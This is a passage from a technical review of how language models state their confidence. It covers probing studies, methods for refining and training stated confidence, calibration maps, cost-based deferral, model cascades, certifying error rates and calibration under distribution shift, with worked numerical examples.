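Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*) looked for the point where a model forms its stated confidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then chose a confidence category. They found that a confidence judgement was already present at the line break right after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a confidence rating.

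Their swap experiment shows this most clearly. They took a question on which the model was confident and replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question on which it was not confident. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swapping activations between two questions on which the model was confident had a smaller effect.

They then blocked the model's access to parts of the text while it wrote its confidence. Blocking the question and answer changed the confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed it in about 21% of cases. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored judgement instead of examining the answer again, although other routes probably contribute.

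This judgement reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports the idea that stated confidence contains additional information, because stated confidence helped predict when models would decline to answer even after the researchers accounted for calibrated token probabilities.

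But the extra content doesn't necessarily make the confidence more accurate. In the experiment with Gemma, the average token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Gemma also used both ends of the confidence scale, so we can't infer from the experiment what a model that nearly always writes 95 has stored.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts, then trained a linear probe to predict this rate from the model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the actual rate at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity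 below 0.04.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the necessary information but fail to use it when they write a confidence number. The first probe's correlation is good evidence that the information is present, but the right angle between the two probes is weaker evidence that the models fail to use it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Two probes at right angles can also give correlated outputs if activations tend to vary along both directions at once. Comparing the AUROCs of the first probe and the stated confidence on the same questions would test the claim better.

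The similarity between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy also depended on the wording of the request. It was as high as 0.26 when the models rated their confidence without solving the problem, and as low as −0.63 when they did both in one response. Asking for confidence separately may therefore preserve more of the order.

Miao and Ungar used the probe to correct the model's stated confidence. They calibrated the probe's prediction with isotonic regression, then added a vector to the model's activations to push the stated confidence towards the calibrated value. On a set of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

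This took 50 confidence samples per question, and the improvement came from the probe. An operator who can read the activations could report the probe's calibrated prediction directly. Changing the model's output makes sense mainly if users have to read the confidence in the model's own text. The probe makes its prediction before the model answers, so it estimates the difficulty of the question and cannot choose between two answers.

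### Using token probabilities

Token probabilities are easier to obtain than activations, but how well they rank answers depends on the context in which the analyst measures them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changing only the text before the answer. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, so it looked better than token probability in the first and worse in the second. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Analysts who use token probabilities should therefore record them when the model generates the answer.

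Another option is to use the token probabilities of the confidence score itself. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, replace the number that the model writes with an average over the digits it could have written:

expected confidence = Σ 10d·P(tens digit = d) + Σ d·P(units digit = d)

Both sums run over the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose the model writes 95 for two answers. For the first, it gives the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.95 and the digit 8 a probability of 0.05. For the second, it gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.4. If the units digit is certain to be 5, the expected confidences are 94.5 and 87, so the first answer ranks higher even though the written scores are the same.

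The formula treats the two digits as independent because an API normally returns probabilities only for the text the model wrote. If the model would have followed a 7 with a 0, the true average for the second answer is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85, rather than the formula's 87. The lack of a place for a third digit is a larger problem. If a model splits its probability between 95 and 100 in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, the true average is 97, but the formula treats the 1 in "100" as a tens digit and gives 63. Anyone using the formula with a model that often writes 100 must handle that value separately or ask for a number from 0 to 99.

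Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the method on four classification tasks with Qwen3-32B. The number of distinct scores per task rose from 8–12 to 630–2,227, but average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed. The method needs no extra model call, so even this small improvement takes little added computation where token probabilities are available.

The additional values also let an operator set finer thresholds. On the SST-2 dataset, the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Reaching at least 98% accuracy required rejecting 39.7% of the answers with the written confidence, but only 28.1% with the expected confidence.

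The 98% accuracy target exaggerates this difference. Written confidence already reached 97.9% accuracy at a rejection rate of 23.6%, and one fewer error would have put it above 98%. The published figures imply that the next group to be rejected contained 140 answers with the same written confidence, seven of them wrong. Rejecting 24 of these at random would have given an expected accuracy of 98% at a total rejection rate of 26.4%. At this target, the digit probabilities therefore gave the operator more control but did no better than random selection within the tied group.

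### How interpolation rewards ties

Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that a detail of the evaluation can reverse the ranking of methods. They used the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected. A larger area under the curve (AUARC) is better. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the operator rejects everything. If many answers have the same score, the curve has only a few points, and the analyst must decide how to connect them.

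Linear interpolation draws a straight line between points, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its last value until the next threshold. The ten answers in the first section, five at 90 and five at 60, have an accuracy of 0.6 with none rejected and 0.8 with half rejected. The stepwise area is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. The linear area is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80, because the line rises to an accuracy of 1 within the group at 90, which no threshold can achieve.

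In the extreme case, a constant score has a linear AUARC of (accuracy + 1)/2. Random scores in the experiment had an AUARC of 0.652, which is roughly the average accuracy, so a constant would get about 0.83 with linear interpolation. This is more than any of the tested methods:

| Method | AUROC | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Answers on the five most common scores | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
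| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% | 4.0 |
| One written confidence | 0.661 | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 0.689 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% | 2.3 |
| Average of four written confidences | 0.678 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Expected value over digits | 0.670 | – | 0.736 | 1% | 1.7 |

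Agreement among four answers ranks first under linear interpolation and last under stepwise interpolation. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the stepwise method, which is right for an operator who must treat tied answers alike. But it slightly favours methods with many distinct values, even when those values only break ties at random. Breaking the ties at random in the ten-answer example would raise the expected stepwise area from 0.70 to about 0.73. Some of the expected-value method's gain in AUARC, from 0.713 to 0.736, may come from this effect. AUROC counts ties as one half, so breaking them at random does not change its expected value. Its increase of 0.009 is therefore better evidence of how much the order improved.

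### Averaging repeated confidence scores

If token probabilities are unavailable, repeated sampling can recover some of the same information. Suppose a model acts as if it had an internal confidence that it rounds to the nearest multiple of five. It writes 95 for an answer at 93 and for another at 97, so the two are tied. Asking ten times without randomness gives 95 every time, so averaging doesn't break the tie.

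Now suppose the internal value varies randomly from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 2.5, before the model rounds it. If the value is centered on 93, the model writes 95 in 54% of samples and 90 in 41%. If it is centered on 97, the model writes 95 in 54% and 100 in 42%. Averages over many samples approach 93.0 and 96.9. The noise pushes the value across a rounding boundary more often when its center is closer to that boundary, so the mix of written scores shows where the center lies. Engineers use the same technique, called dithering, when they digitize sound.

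Averaging shows the difference only with enough samples. In this example, the averages of ten samples differ by about three standard errors, and those of four samples by about two. Adding noise after the rounding doesn't help, because the noise has the same distribution whether the original value was 93 or 97. Sun and colleagues confirmed this with real scores. When they added random noise to written confidences, the share of answers they could accept at a fixed error rate stayed the same in 17 of 18 tests.

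In the experiment with Qwen3-32B, averaging four written confidences raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.678 and reduced the share of answers with one of the five most common scores from 92% to 45%. It took four times as much compute as a single written confidence. The small gain suggests that rounding was not the main reason for the weak ranking. Averaging also cannot correct a model that is consistently confident in a wrong answer.

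Repeated sampling can also be used to count how often a model gives the same answer, but how well this works depends on the task. Counting had the highest resolution in the October 2026 study but the lowest AUROC in the table above. The October study used ten samples and mostly open-ended questions, on which an uncertain model can give many different answers. The experiment in the table used only four samples and a few possible labels, so the samples probably agreed too often to separate good answers from bad ones.

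### Asking several questions and combining the replies

Sun and colleagues tried to get a better score by asking the model for more information. They compared seven kinds of score across 25 combinations of model and dataset. The tasks were yes-or-no decisions about short passages, pairs of sentences and biomedical abstracts. The simplest score was a single written confidence. The main alternatives queried the model ten times per case, using either paraphrases of the question or sub-questions, such as whether a passage explicitly supports the answer. A logistic regression fitted on labelled examples then combined the ten replies.

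The sub-questions raised the median number of distinct confidence levels from 6 to 228, and the share of cases at the most common level fell from 58% to 3%. GPT-5-nano was an exception on all three datasets, with a single level both before and after. A regression can't distinguish between cases if all ten replies are constant across them.

The ranking improved much less often. Sun and colleagues measured it with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a score separates "yes" cases from "no" cases. The sub-questions improved PR-AUC in 4 of the 25 combinations, and the paraphrases improved it in 9. The area under the risk-coverage curve instead depends on whether answers are correct. On that measure, a single written confidence was better in 12 combinations and the sub-questions were better in 10.

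The PR-AUC results seem to contain the interpolation error that Merdjanovska and colleagues describe. A constant score should have a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive cases, which was between 0.62 and 0.66. The published PR-AUCs for GPT-5-nano's single-level scores are between 0.811 and 0.830, exactly halfway between that share and 1, as linear interpolation would give. The error favours the single written confidence, which has many ties, over scores with hundreds of levels, so the low counts of 4 and 9 may understate how often the additional queries improved the order.

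The share of answers accepted at an error rate of 5% does not depend on interpolation. The sub-questions increased it in only 11 of the 25 combinations, even though Sun and colleagues chose the best threshold on the test data, which tends to help scores with more thresholds.

Weaker models benefited most. For Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of sentences, the area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 0.257 to 0.099. But the regression can also change the model's "yes" to a "no", so some of this gain comes from more correct answers rather than better confidence in the same answers. For GPT-4.1-mini on biomedical abstracts, the sub-questions lowered PR-AUC from 0.953 to 0.667, while paraphrases gave 0.960. The hand-written sub-questions apparently suited that model poorly. Both methods need ten calls per case, and the sub-questions also need at least 155 labelled examples.

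Asking for three decimal places lowered PR-AUC in all six combinations that Sun and colleagues tested. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical abstracts, it fell from 0.936 to 0.580. They attribute this to noise in the extra digits, but such noise could only reorder answers that had been tied or nearly tied. A PR-AUC of 0.580 is below the 0.62 expected from a random order, so the new prompt must also have changed the leading digits or the model's decisions.

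### Comparing an answer with its rivals

A high confidence score is not very informative if the model would give the same score to any plausible answer. To check for this, distractor-normalized coherence (DiNCo), a method by Victor Wang and Elias Stengel-Eskin, has the model generate rival answers and rate its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers, and combines the result with agreement among samples.

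Suppose a model gives 95 to "1869" as the year the Suez Canal opened, but gives 80 to "1859" and 75 to "1871" when asked about them separately. Dividing 95 by the sum of the three ratings gives a normalized confidence of 95/250 = 0.38. On another question, the answer also gets 95, but its rivals get 5 and 0, so its normalized confidence is 0.95. The two answers had the same original score, but the ratings of their rivals separate them.

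Kim and Kang found that when they supplied answers for models to rate, stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Normalization is meant to exploit this weakness. It divides each answer's confidence by the total for all the rival answers, so a model that rates them all highly ends up with a low score for each. Dividing by the same total leaves the answers in the same order, so normalization does not help to choose between them. Kim and Kang also found that models tend to favour their own wrong answers. If a model rates its wrong answer at 95 and every rival near zero, the normalized score stays high.

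Asking for two guesses in a single response also makes the model consider an alternative, but takes less computation than DiNCo, which needs a separate rating for every rival. It takes about a third more computation than asking for one written confidence. In the table above, this prompt had the highest AUROC, 0.689, although 93% of its scores still fell on the five most common values. The expected value over digits improved the order less, even though it added hundreds of distinct scores.

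### Training models to state their confidence

The methods so far add work to every new question. Training moves most of that work to an earlier stage, so that the model can afterwards write a better number in a single response. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in this way in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*:

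1. The model answers each training question ten times, and the researchers record the share of samples that agree with the most common answer.
2. They replace each level of agreement with the accuracy observed at that level.
3. They add a little random noise to the result.
4. They train the model to give the most common answer together with this number.

The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini. For each of the first three rows, the researchers trained a separate model on other questions from the same set. For the last three rows, they trained one model on the first three sets combined and tested it on unfamiliar subjects.

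| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA, medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench, law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROCs reflect better confidence scores. Before training, the scores on GSM8K arithmetic problems ranked correct answers above incorrect ones at close to chance, and no increasing map could have improved that ranking. On TruthfulQA, the ranking improved but calibration got worse. A model trained on one subject and used on another may therefore still need a calibration map for the new subject.

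Steyvers and colleagues also repeated the training without step 2 or step 3. Leaving out step 2 raised ECE by 0.27 but changed AUROC by 0.01. This fits the invariance result, because step 2 is a calibration map applied to the training targets instead of the model's output. The noise added in step 3 increased the number of distinct scores on TriviaQA from 12 to 81 but did not improve the ranking of answers. Average AUROC was 0.76 with the noise and 0.77 without it.

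The model learned a fairly specific skill, since training it only to say which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly did not improve its confidence scores for single answers. Training it on both tasks raised AUROC on the new subjects further, to 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66.

Reinforcement learning can train on correctness directly, without first measuring agreement. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model that stated a confidence p with 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for an incorrect one. This reward equals the answer's correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared error of the stated confidence. As with the Brier score, the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. Because the reward also counts accuracy, the model cannot increase it by giving a wrong answer with honest low confidence when it could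 have answered correctly.

On factual questions, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant confidence of 35.8% would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model's scores contain information about individual answers. These figures don't show how much of that information the original scores already contained. Fitting a calibration map to the original model's scores would show how much of the improvement came from correcting the scale and how much, if any, came from ordering the answers better.

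Training does not always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that its pre-registered attempt failed on Gemma 3 4B, and that the method worked only with a change made after seeing the results. Training also requires access to the model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service, whereas an operator can ask for a second guess through any text interface.

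## Which decisions calibration improves

Calibration can improve a decision that compares a model's confidence score with something other than that model's own scores, such as the harm an error would cause or another model's confidence. An increasing calibration map does not change a decision that only compares the model's answers with each other, such as choosing the least confident fifth for a reviewer to check.

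### Answering or deferring at a known cost

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 4, passing the question to a human has a loss of 1, and a correct answer has a loss of 0. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected loss of 4(1 − p), so the system should answer when 4(1 − p) ≤ 1, which means p ≥ 0.75.

The five equally large groups from the mathematical section, with accuracies of 95%, 85%, 75%, 60% and 35%, show what this rule needs. Score set A gives them five different scores from 99 down to 95, B gives 95 to the first four groups and 90 to the last, and C gives 95 to all. Every raw score is above 0.75, so the system answers everything, at a cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.20 per question. With ideal calibration, the costs differ:

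- With A, the system answers the first three groups and defers the other two, at a cost of 0.76.
- With B, it answers the four tied groups, now scored at 79%, and defers the last, at a cost of 0.88.
- With C, every answer gets 70%, so the system defers everything, at a cost of 1.00.

Calibration adds 0.20 per question even for the constant score, because it corrects the default action. An analyst who knew only the model's overall accuracy could have made the same correction.

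*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that no decision based on the score alone can do better than comparing the calibrated score with the break-even probability. It also proves that moving the raw threshold works equally well if accuracy never falls as the score rises. With A, the operator can answer at raw scores of 97 and above. Finding that threshold takes labelled answers, as calibration does, but with calibration the operator can change the costs later without searching for a new threshold.

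| Cost of an error | Break-even probability | Raw scores | A, calibrated | B, calibrated | C, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Calibration reduces expected loss only when it changes the decision on an answer. If the answers whose decisions change have accuracy c, each change reduces the loss by the error penalty times the distance between c and the break-even probability. With B and an error penalty of 4, the decision changes only for the last group, which reduces the loss by 0.2 × 4 × (0.75 − 0.35) = 0.32 per question. With an error penalty of 2, calibrating C does not reduce the loss, although its scores are 25 points too high, because answering every question was already the best decision.

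ECE is therefore a poor guide to how much calibration will improve decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, with 11 break-even probabilities. Their estimate of the gain, based on the formula above, explained 88% of the variation in the actual gains from isotonic regression. Measures of calibration error such as ECE had almost no correlation with those gains.

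They also bound the cost that remains because answers of different reliability share a score. For C at an error cost of 4, the bounds are 0.04 and 0.33 per question, and the actual excess over A is 0.24. This grouping loss adds the most cost when the calibrated score is close to the break-even probability, because answers whose reliability falls on either side of it then receive the same decision. An analyst can use such an estimate to judge whether a better signal is worth obtaining. In the experiments, the estimate explained about half of the variation in what fine-tuning and similar methods gained beyond recalibration, while ECE, the Brier score and AUROC explained at most a tenth.

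### The cost rule on support tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applied the cost rule to IT support tickets. Sending a ticket to the wrong team cost 5 and human sorting cost 1, so the break-even probability was 0.80. Four language models sorted 1,000 tickets into eight categories, with and without examples in the prompt.

GPT-4o-mini with examples behaved like score set C. It gave every ticket a confidence of 100% but sorted only 45.9% correctly. A system that used those scores unchanged would have routed every ticket automatically, at an average cost of 5 × 0.541 = 2.71 per ticket. Isotonic regression changed every 100% to 48%, so the rule sent every ticket to a human, at a cost of 1.00 per ticket. AUROC was 0.500 before and after calibration.

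Seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt deferred every ticket. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 tickets, all correctly, and reduced the cost to 0.981. These results are partly due to the test, which gave the models only the category names and at most 24 examples, with no definitions of categories such as "Miscellaneous".

A conventional logistic regression trained on 33,486 tickets shows how choosing a threshold on raw scores can substitute for calibration. On separate labelled data, Gupta found that a threshold of 0.60 had the lowest cost of the five tested. On the test tickets, its average cost was 0.472 per ticket, compared with 0.556 at the nominal break-even threshold of 0.80. The lower threshold did better because the classifier was underconfident, and its true chance of being right passed 80% at a raw score of about 0.60. The published coverages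 and accuracies show that it was right on about 85% of tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70, and about 73% of those between 0.50 and 0.60.

### Reviewing the least confident answers

Suppose a team has time to check 20% of the answers and wants to catch as many errors as possible. In the five-group example, the last group contains 65 of every 150 errors. Both A and B give that group the lowest score, so the team catches 65/150 = 43% of the errors. With C, the team has to choose at random and catches 20%. Calibration does not change these figures.

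If the team can check 40% of the answers, A becomes better than B. With A, it reviews the last two groups and catches 70% of the errors. With B, it reviews the last group and a random quarter of the tied answers, and catches 58%. With C, it catches 40%.

The team can choose the order and size of the review without labelled answers, but labels help it estimate how many errors it will catch and check whether the ranking is good.

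### Choosing between two models

In a cascade, a small, cheaper model answers first, and the system passes some questions to a larger one. If the system compares the two models' confidence, their scores must be on the same scale. Suppose the small model is right 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and the large model is right 85% of the time when it states 90%. The system would pick the small model's answer from the raw scores, but calibration would lower the scores to 70% and 85%, so it would pick the large model's answer instead.

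Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a cascade on this comparison in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*. They calibrated each model's logit-based confidence and grouped questions by the small model's confidence. For each group, they measured how much more confident the large model was on average, and they used the large model only where this advantage was large. Calibration can change which groups those are, even if both calibration maps are increasing, because rescaling the two models' scores separately can change how the differences between them rank.

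With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, calibrated confidence was a better basis than raw confidence for choosing which questions to send to the larger model. This held on all five question sets, which covered programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge. On a set of photographs, calibration made little difference because the small model was already well calibrated. The calibration method hardly mattered either. On MMLU, histogram binning, temperature scaling and Platt scaling all recovered about 70% of the accuracy gap between the two models, averaged over all shares of questions sent to the large one, compared with 50% for random choice.

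Many cascades use only the small model's score and pass on every question below a threshold. If the operator sets that threshold by a budget, for example by passing on the lowest 30%, calibration again changes nothing. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives what such a cascade gains over passing on the same number of questions at random. For each model, let π be its accuracy, and let AUROC measure how well the *small* model's score separates that model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The quantity Γ is then

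Γ = π(1 − π)(AUROC − 1/2)

The gain in accuracy, averaged over all shares of questions passed on, is Γ for the small model minus Γ for the large one.

Suppose the small model has the accuracies and scores of set A, so its Γ is 0.21 × 0.276 = 0.058. If the large model is right 85% of the time in every group, its Γ is zero and the cascade gains 5.8 percentage points. If the large model is instead right 100%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of the time in the five groups, its overall accuracy is still 85%, but its Γ is 0.038 and the gain falls to 2.0 points. The gain falls because the cascade sends the large model questions that it also tends to get wrong. A high AUROC for the small model is therefore not enough, because the cascade also needs a score that identifies questions on which the large model would do better.

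Bouchard tested cascades drawn from eight models on five question sets, using nine kinds of score. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

### Estimating accuracy and reporting a number

The average of calibrated scores estimates overall accuracy. In the five-group example, the three score sets have raw averages of 97%, 94% and 95%, but each has a calibrated average of 70%. The analyst already knew that figure from the labelled answers used for calibration, so the estimate becomes useful only when the mix of questions changes.

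If the hardest group doubles to 40% of all questions and the other four shrink to 15% each, true accuracy falls to 61%. The calibrated averages for A and B also fall to 61%, because both have a separate score for the hardest group. C's average stays at 70%. If the mix changed only among the first four groups, B's average would not change either, because B gives them all the same score.

The simplest benefit of calibration is to people who read the scores. A reader who sees "95%" on a single answer usually has no record of earlier answers to correct it with, and a calibrated score needs no such correction. With C, however, every answer would be scored 70%, so stating the model's accuracy once would be just as informative.

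### Certifying an error rate

An operator may have a limit on errors instead of a cost for each one. The threshold then has to keep the error rate among accepted answers below, say, 20%. An observed error rate below the limit is not enough, because the sample may have been lucky. Shen therefore requires a statistical guarantee:

1. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them.
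2. Compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors would still be at least δ.
3. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, defer everything.

Shen wanted a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, so δ would be 0.05 for one threshold chosen in advance. Testing twenty thresholds creates twenty chances to be misled by a lucky sample, so the procedure divides δ by the number of thresholds, which gives 0.0025.

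This makes small samples expensive. With 200 accepted answers and twenty candidate thresholds, a limit of 20% allows at most 24 errors, and a limit of 10% allows at most 8. Without the correction for choosing a threshold, the stricter limit would allow 12. Shen's calibration sets had 200 questions each, and only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed at 20%:

| Model and questions | Coverage | Error rate, accepted answers | Error rate, all answers |
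|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

On ARC, both models were well within the limit without deferring any questions. Only the third result depended on the confidence score. Gemma 3 12B had an error rate of 10.8% on ARC but did not pass. At that rate, 200 questions would produce about 22 errors on average, so a slightly different sample might have changed whether it passed.

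No combination passed at a limit of 10%. Even the most accurate one would make about 16 errors in 200 questions, twice the number allowed. That combination might well pass with a larger calibration set, so the result depends as much on the amount of labelled data as on the scores.

Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the order of the scores, so the same guarantee holds on the raw scale. For Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, the certified threshold was 0.702 after calibration. The system deferred a legal question with a stated confidence of 90% because its calibrated score was 0.696, and the model's answer was wrong. Shen advises against certifying isotonic regression this way because it uses the labels to decide which scores to merge.

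### Moving a threshold to other questions

Shen also chose thresholds on ARC for a 20% error limit and applied them to TruthfulQA. With raw scores, all five models exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature on each question set reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but also reduced its coverage from 99% to 35%. The transferred threshold accepted 98% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, half of which were wrong, and none of Gemma 3 4B's.

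A threshold chosen for an average error rate can fail on new questions, even if every score stays perfectly calibrated. With calibrated A, a threshold of 75 accepts the first three groups, which have an average error rate of 15%. Suppose the first two groups shrink to 10% of the questions each and the third grows to 40%. The same threshold now accepts answers with an error rate of 20%, because more of them score just above it. The cost rule avoids this problem because an answer that is right 75% of the time is worth giving at an error cost of 4, whatever the other questions are.

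*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also concludes that an operator needs labelled examples from the new question set to certify a threshold there. In a transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, both sets of open-ended factual questions, the system answered no questions under any of four strategies. The paper attributes this to differences between the two sets, but one of the strategies used only TriviaQA labels, so either the score or the number of labels must have been inadequate on TriviaQA.

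### When the inputs change

A calibration map describes how a model behaved on the questions used to fit the map. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tests the effect of degraded images. Qwen2-VL-2B identified dishes in 100 photographs, choosing from four options, and stated its confidence, first with the original photographs and then with blurred, compressed, tilted, overexposed and darkened copies.

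On clean photographs, the model was right 99% of the time but its confidence was about 90%, so the fitted temperature was 0.50. This squares the odds and turns 90% into 98.8%. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest photographs, accuracy dropped to 22%, close to chance, while average confidence fell by only 3 points. The same temperature raised ECE on these photographs from 0.650 to 0.756.

Ferdous attributes the failure to the nearly constant score, which contains no information for temperature scaling to recover. That explains why no map could have identified the errors, but ECE rose because the map had learned to increase confidence, while the dark photographs required a large decrease. A temperature of 2 would have lowered a confidence of 90% to 75% and reduced ECE.

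A map fitted before the shift can still help if the shift makes an existing error worse in the same direction. Khan and Misri converted their test questions to capital letters, which lowered the Laya model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A map fitted on the original text reduced this ECE to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116, so the old map achieved 63% of the new map's improvement.

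Results are similarly mixed when a calibration method is fitted on one question set and applied to another. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a learned method fitted on one set of factual questions lowered average ECE by about 14 points on others but raised AUROC by only 0.2 points. It transferred less well to and from PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one version of its method was well calibrated on familiar questions but did worse than raw token probabilities when transferred between two sets of mathematics problems.

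### When the base rate changes

The right correction depends on what has changed. In *covariate shift*, the mix of questions changes, but the chance of a correct answer to any given question stays the same. An analyst can give more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones, provided there are enough of them. In *label shift*, the share of correct answers changes, but the distribution of scores within each group, correct and incorrect, stays the same.

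Label shift has a simple correction. If overall accuracy changes from π to π′, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, the odds of a correct answer shrink to 3/7 of their old value. The calibrated scores in A fall from 95%, 85%, 75%, 60% and 35% to 89%, 71%, 56%, 39% and 19%. With an error penalty of 4, the system should now answer only the first group. For a Platt map of the log-odds, this correction changes only the constant b, so the analyst needs enough new labels to estimate one accuracy but can keep the slope.

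Adjusting the base rate preserves the ranking of the scores. Pure label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so a clear change in AUROC is evidence against pure label shift. On the darkest food photographs, the AUROC of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.92 to 0.62, so adjusting the base rate would not have made them useful again. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which recalibrates language models that judge other models' answers, tests the assumptions behind covariate shift and label shift separately. It also cautions that the failure of one weighting method does not prove that the relationship between question and correctness has changed.

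An operator who expects some calibration error to remain can also choose a safer threshold. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives thresholds that minimize the largest possible excess loss for a given amount of miscalibration. When the losses are unequal enough, these thresholds differ from the break-even probability.

### Rejecting answers that the map fits badly

If one temperature cannot suit all answers, a system can withhold its confidence for the answers that the temperature fits worst. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) train a small selection network together with a temperature or Platt map in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*. The network uses the main model's internal representation of each input to reject a fixed share of cases, so the map only has to fit the rest. Suppose most inputs need a temperature of 2, but a few unusual ones need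 their confidence reversed. No single temperature can calibrate them all, but the system can calibrate the usual inputs perfectly if it rejects the others.

Because the network selects cases to improve calibration, it may reject answers that are very likely to be correct. Among cases with a confidence of 70%, it may reject those that are right 99% of the time and keep those that are right 70% of the time. Tests on new data from two sources showed both gains and losses in accuracy. The table gives averages over coverages from 50% to 100%, except for temperature scaling, which keeps every case.

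| Method | ECE, cell images | Accuracy, cell images | ECE, corrupted photographs | Accuracy, corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, no rejection | 0.055 | 27.4% | 0.041 | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling, least confident rejected | 0.071 | 35.3% | 0.048 | 55.3% |
| Selective recalibration, trained jointly | 0.039 | 21.8% | 0.026 | 50.0% |

On both sets, selective recalibration had the lowest ECE of the three, but rejecting the least confident cases gave the highest accuracy, so it is the better choice for an operator who wants to avoid errors. Selective recalibration makes more sense when someone will use the probabilities directly, such as a doctor weighing a 30% risk of disease, and can accept having no probability for some cases. Zollo and colleagues tested it only on image models, so its value for written confidence scores is unknown.

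### A check before calibrating

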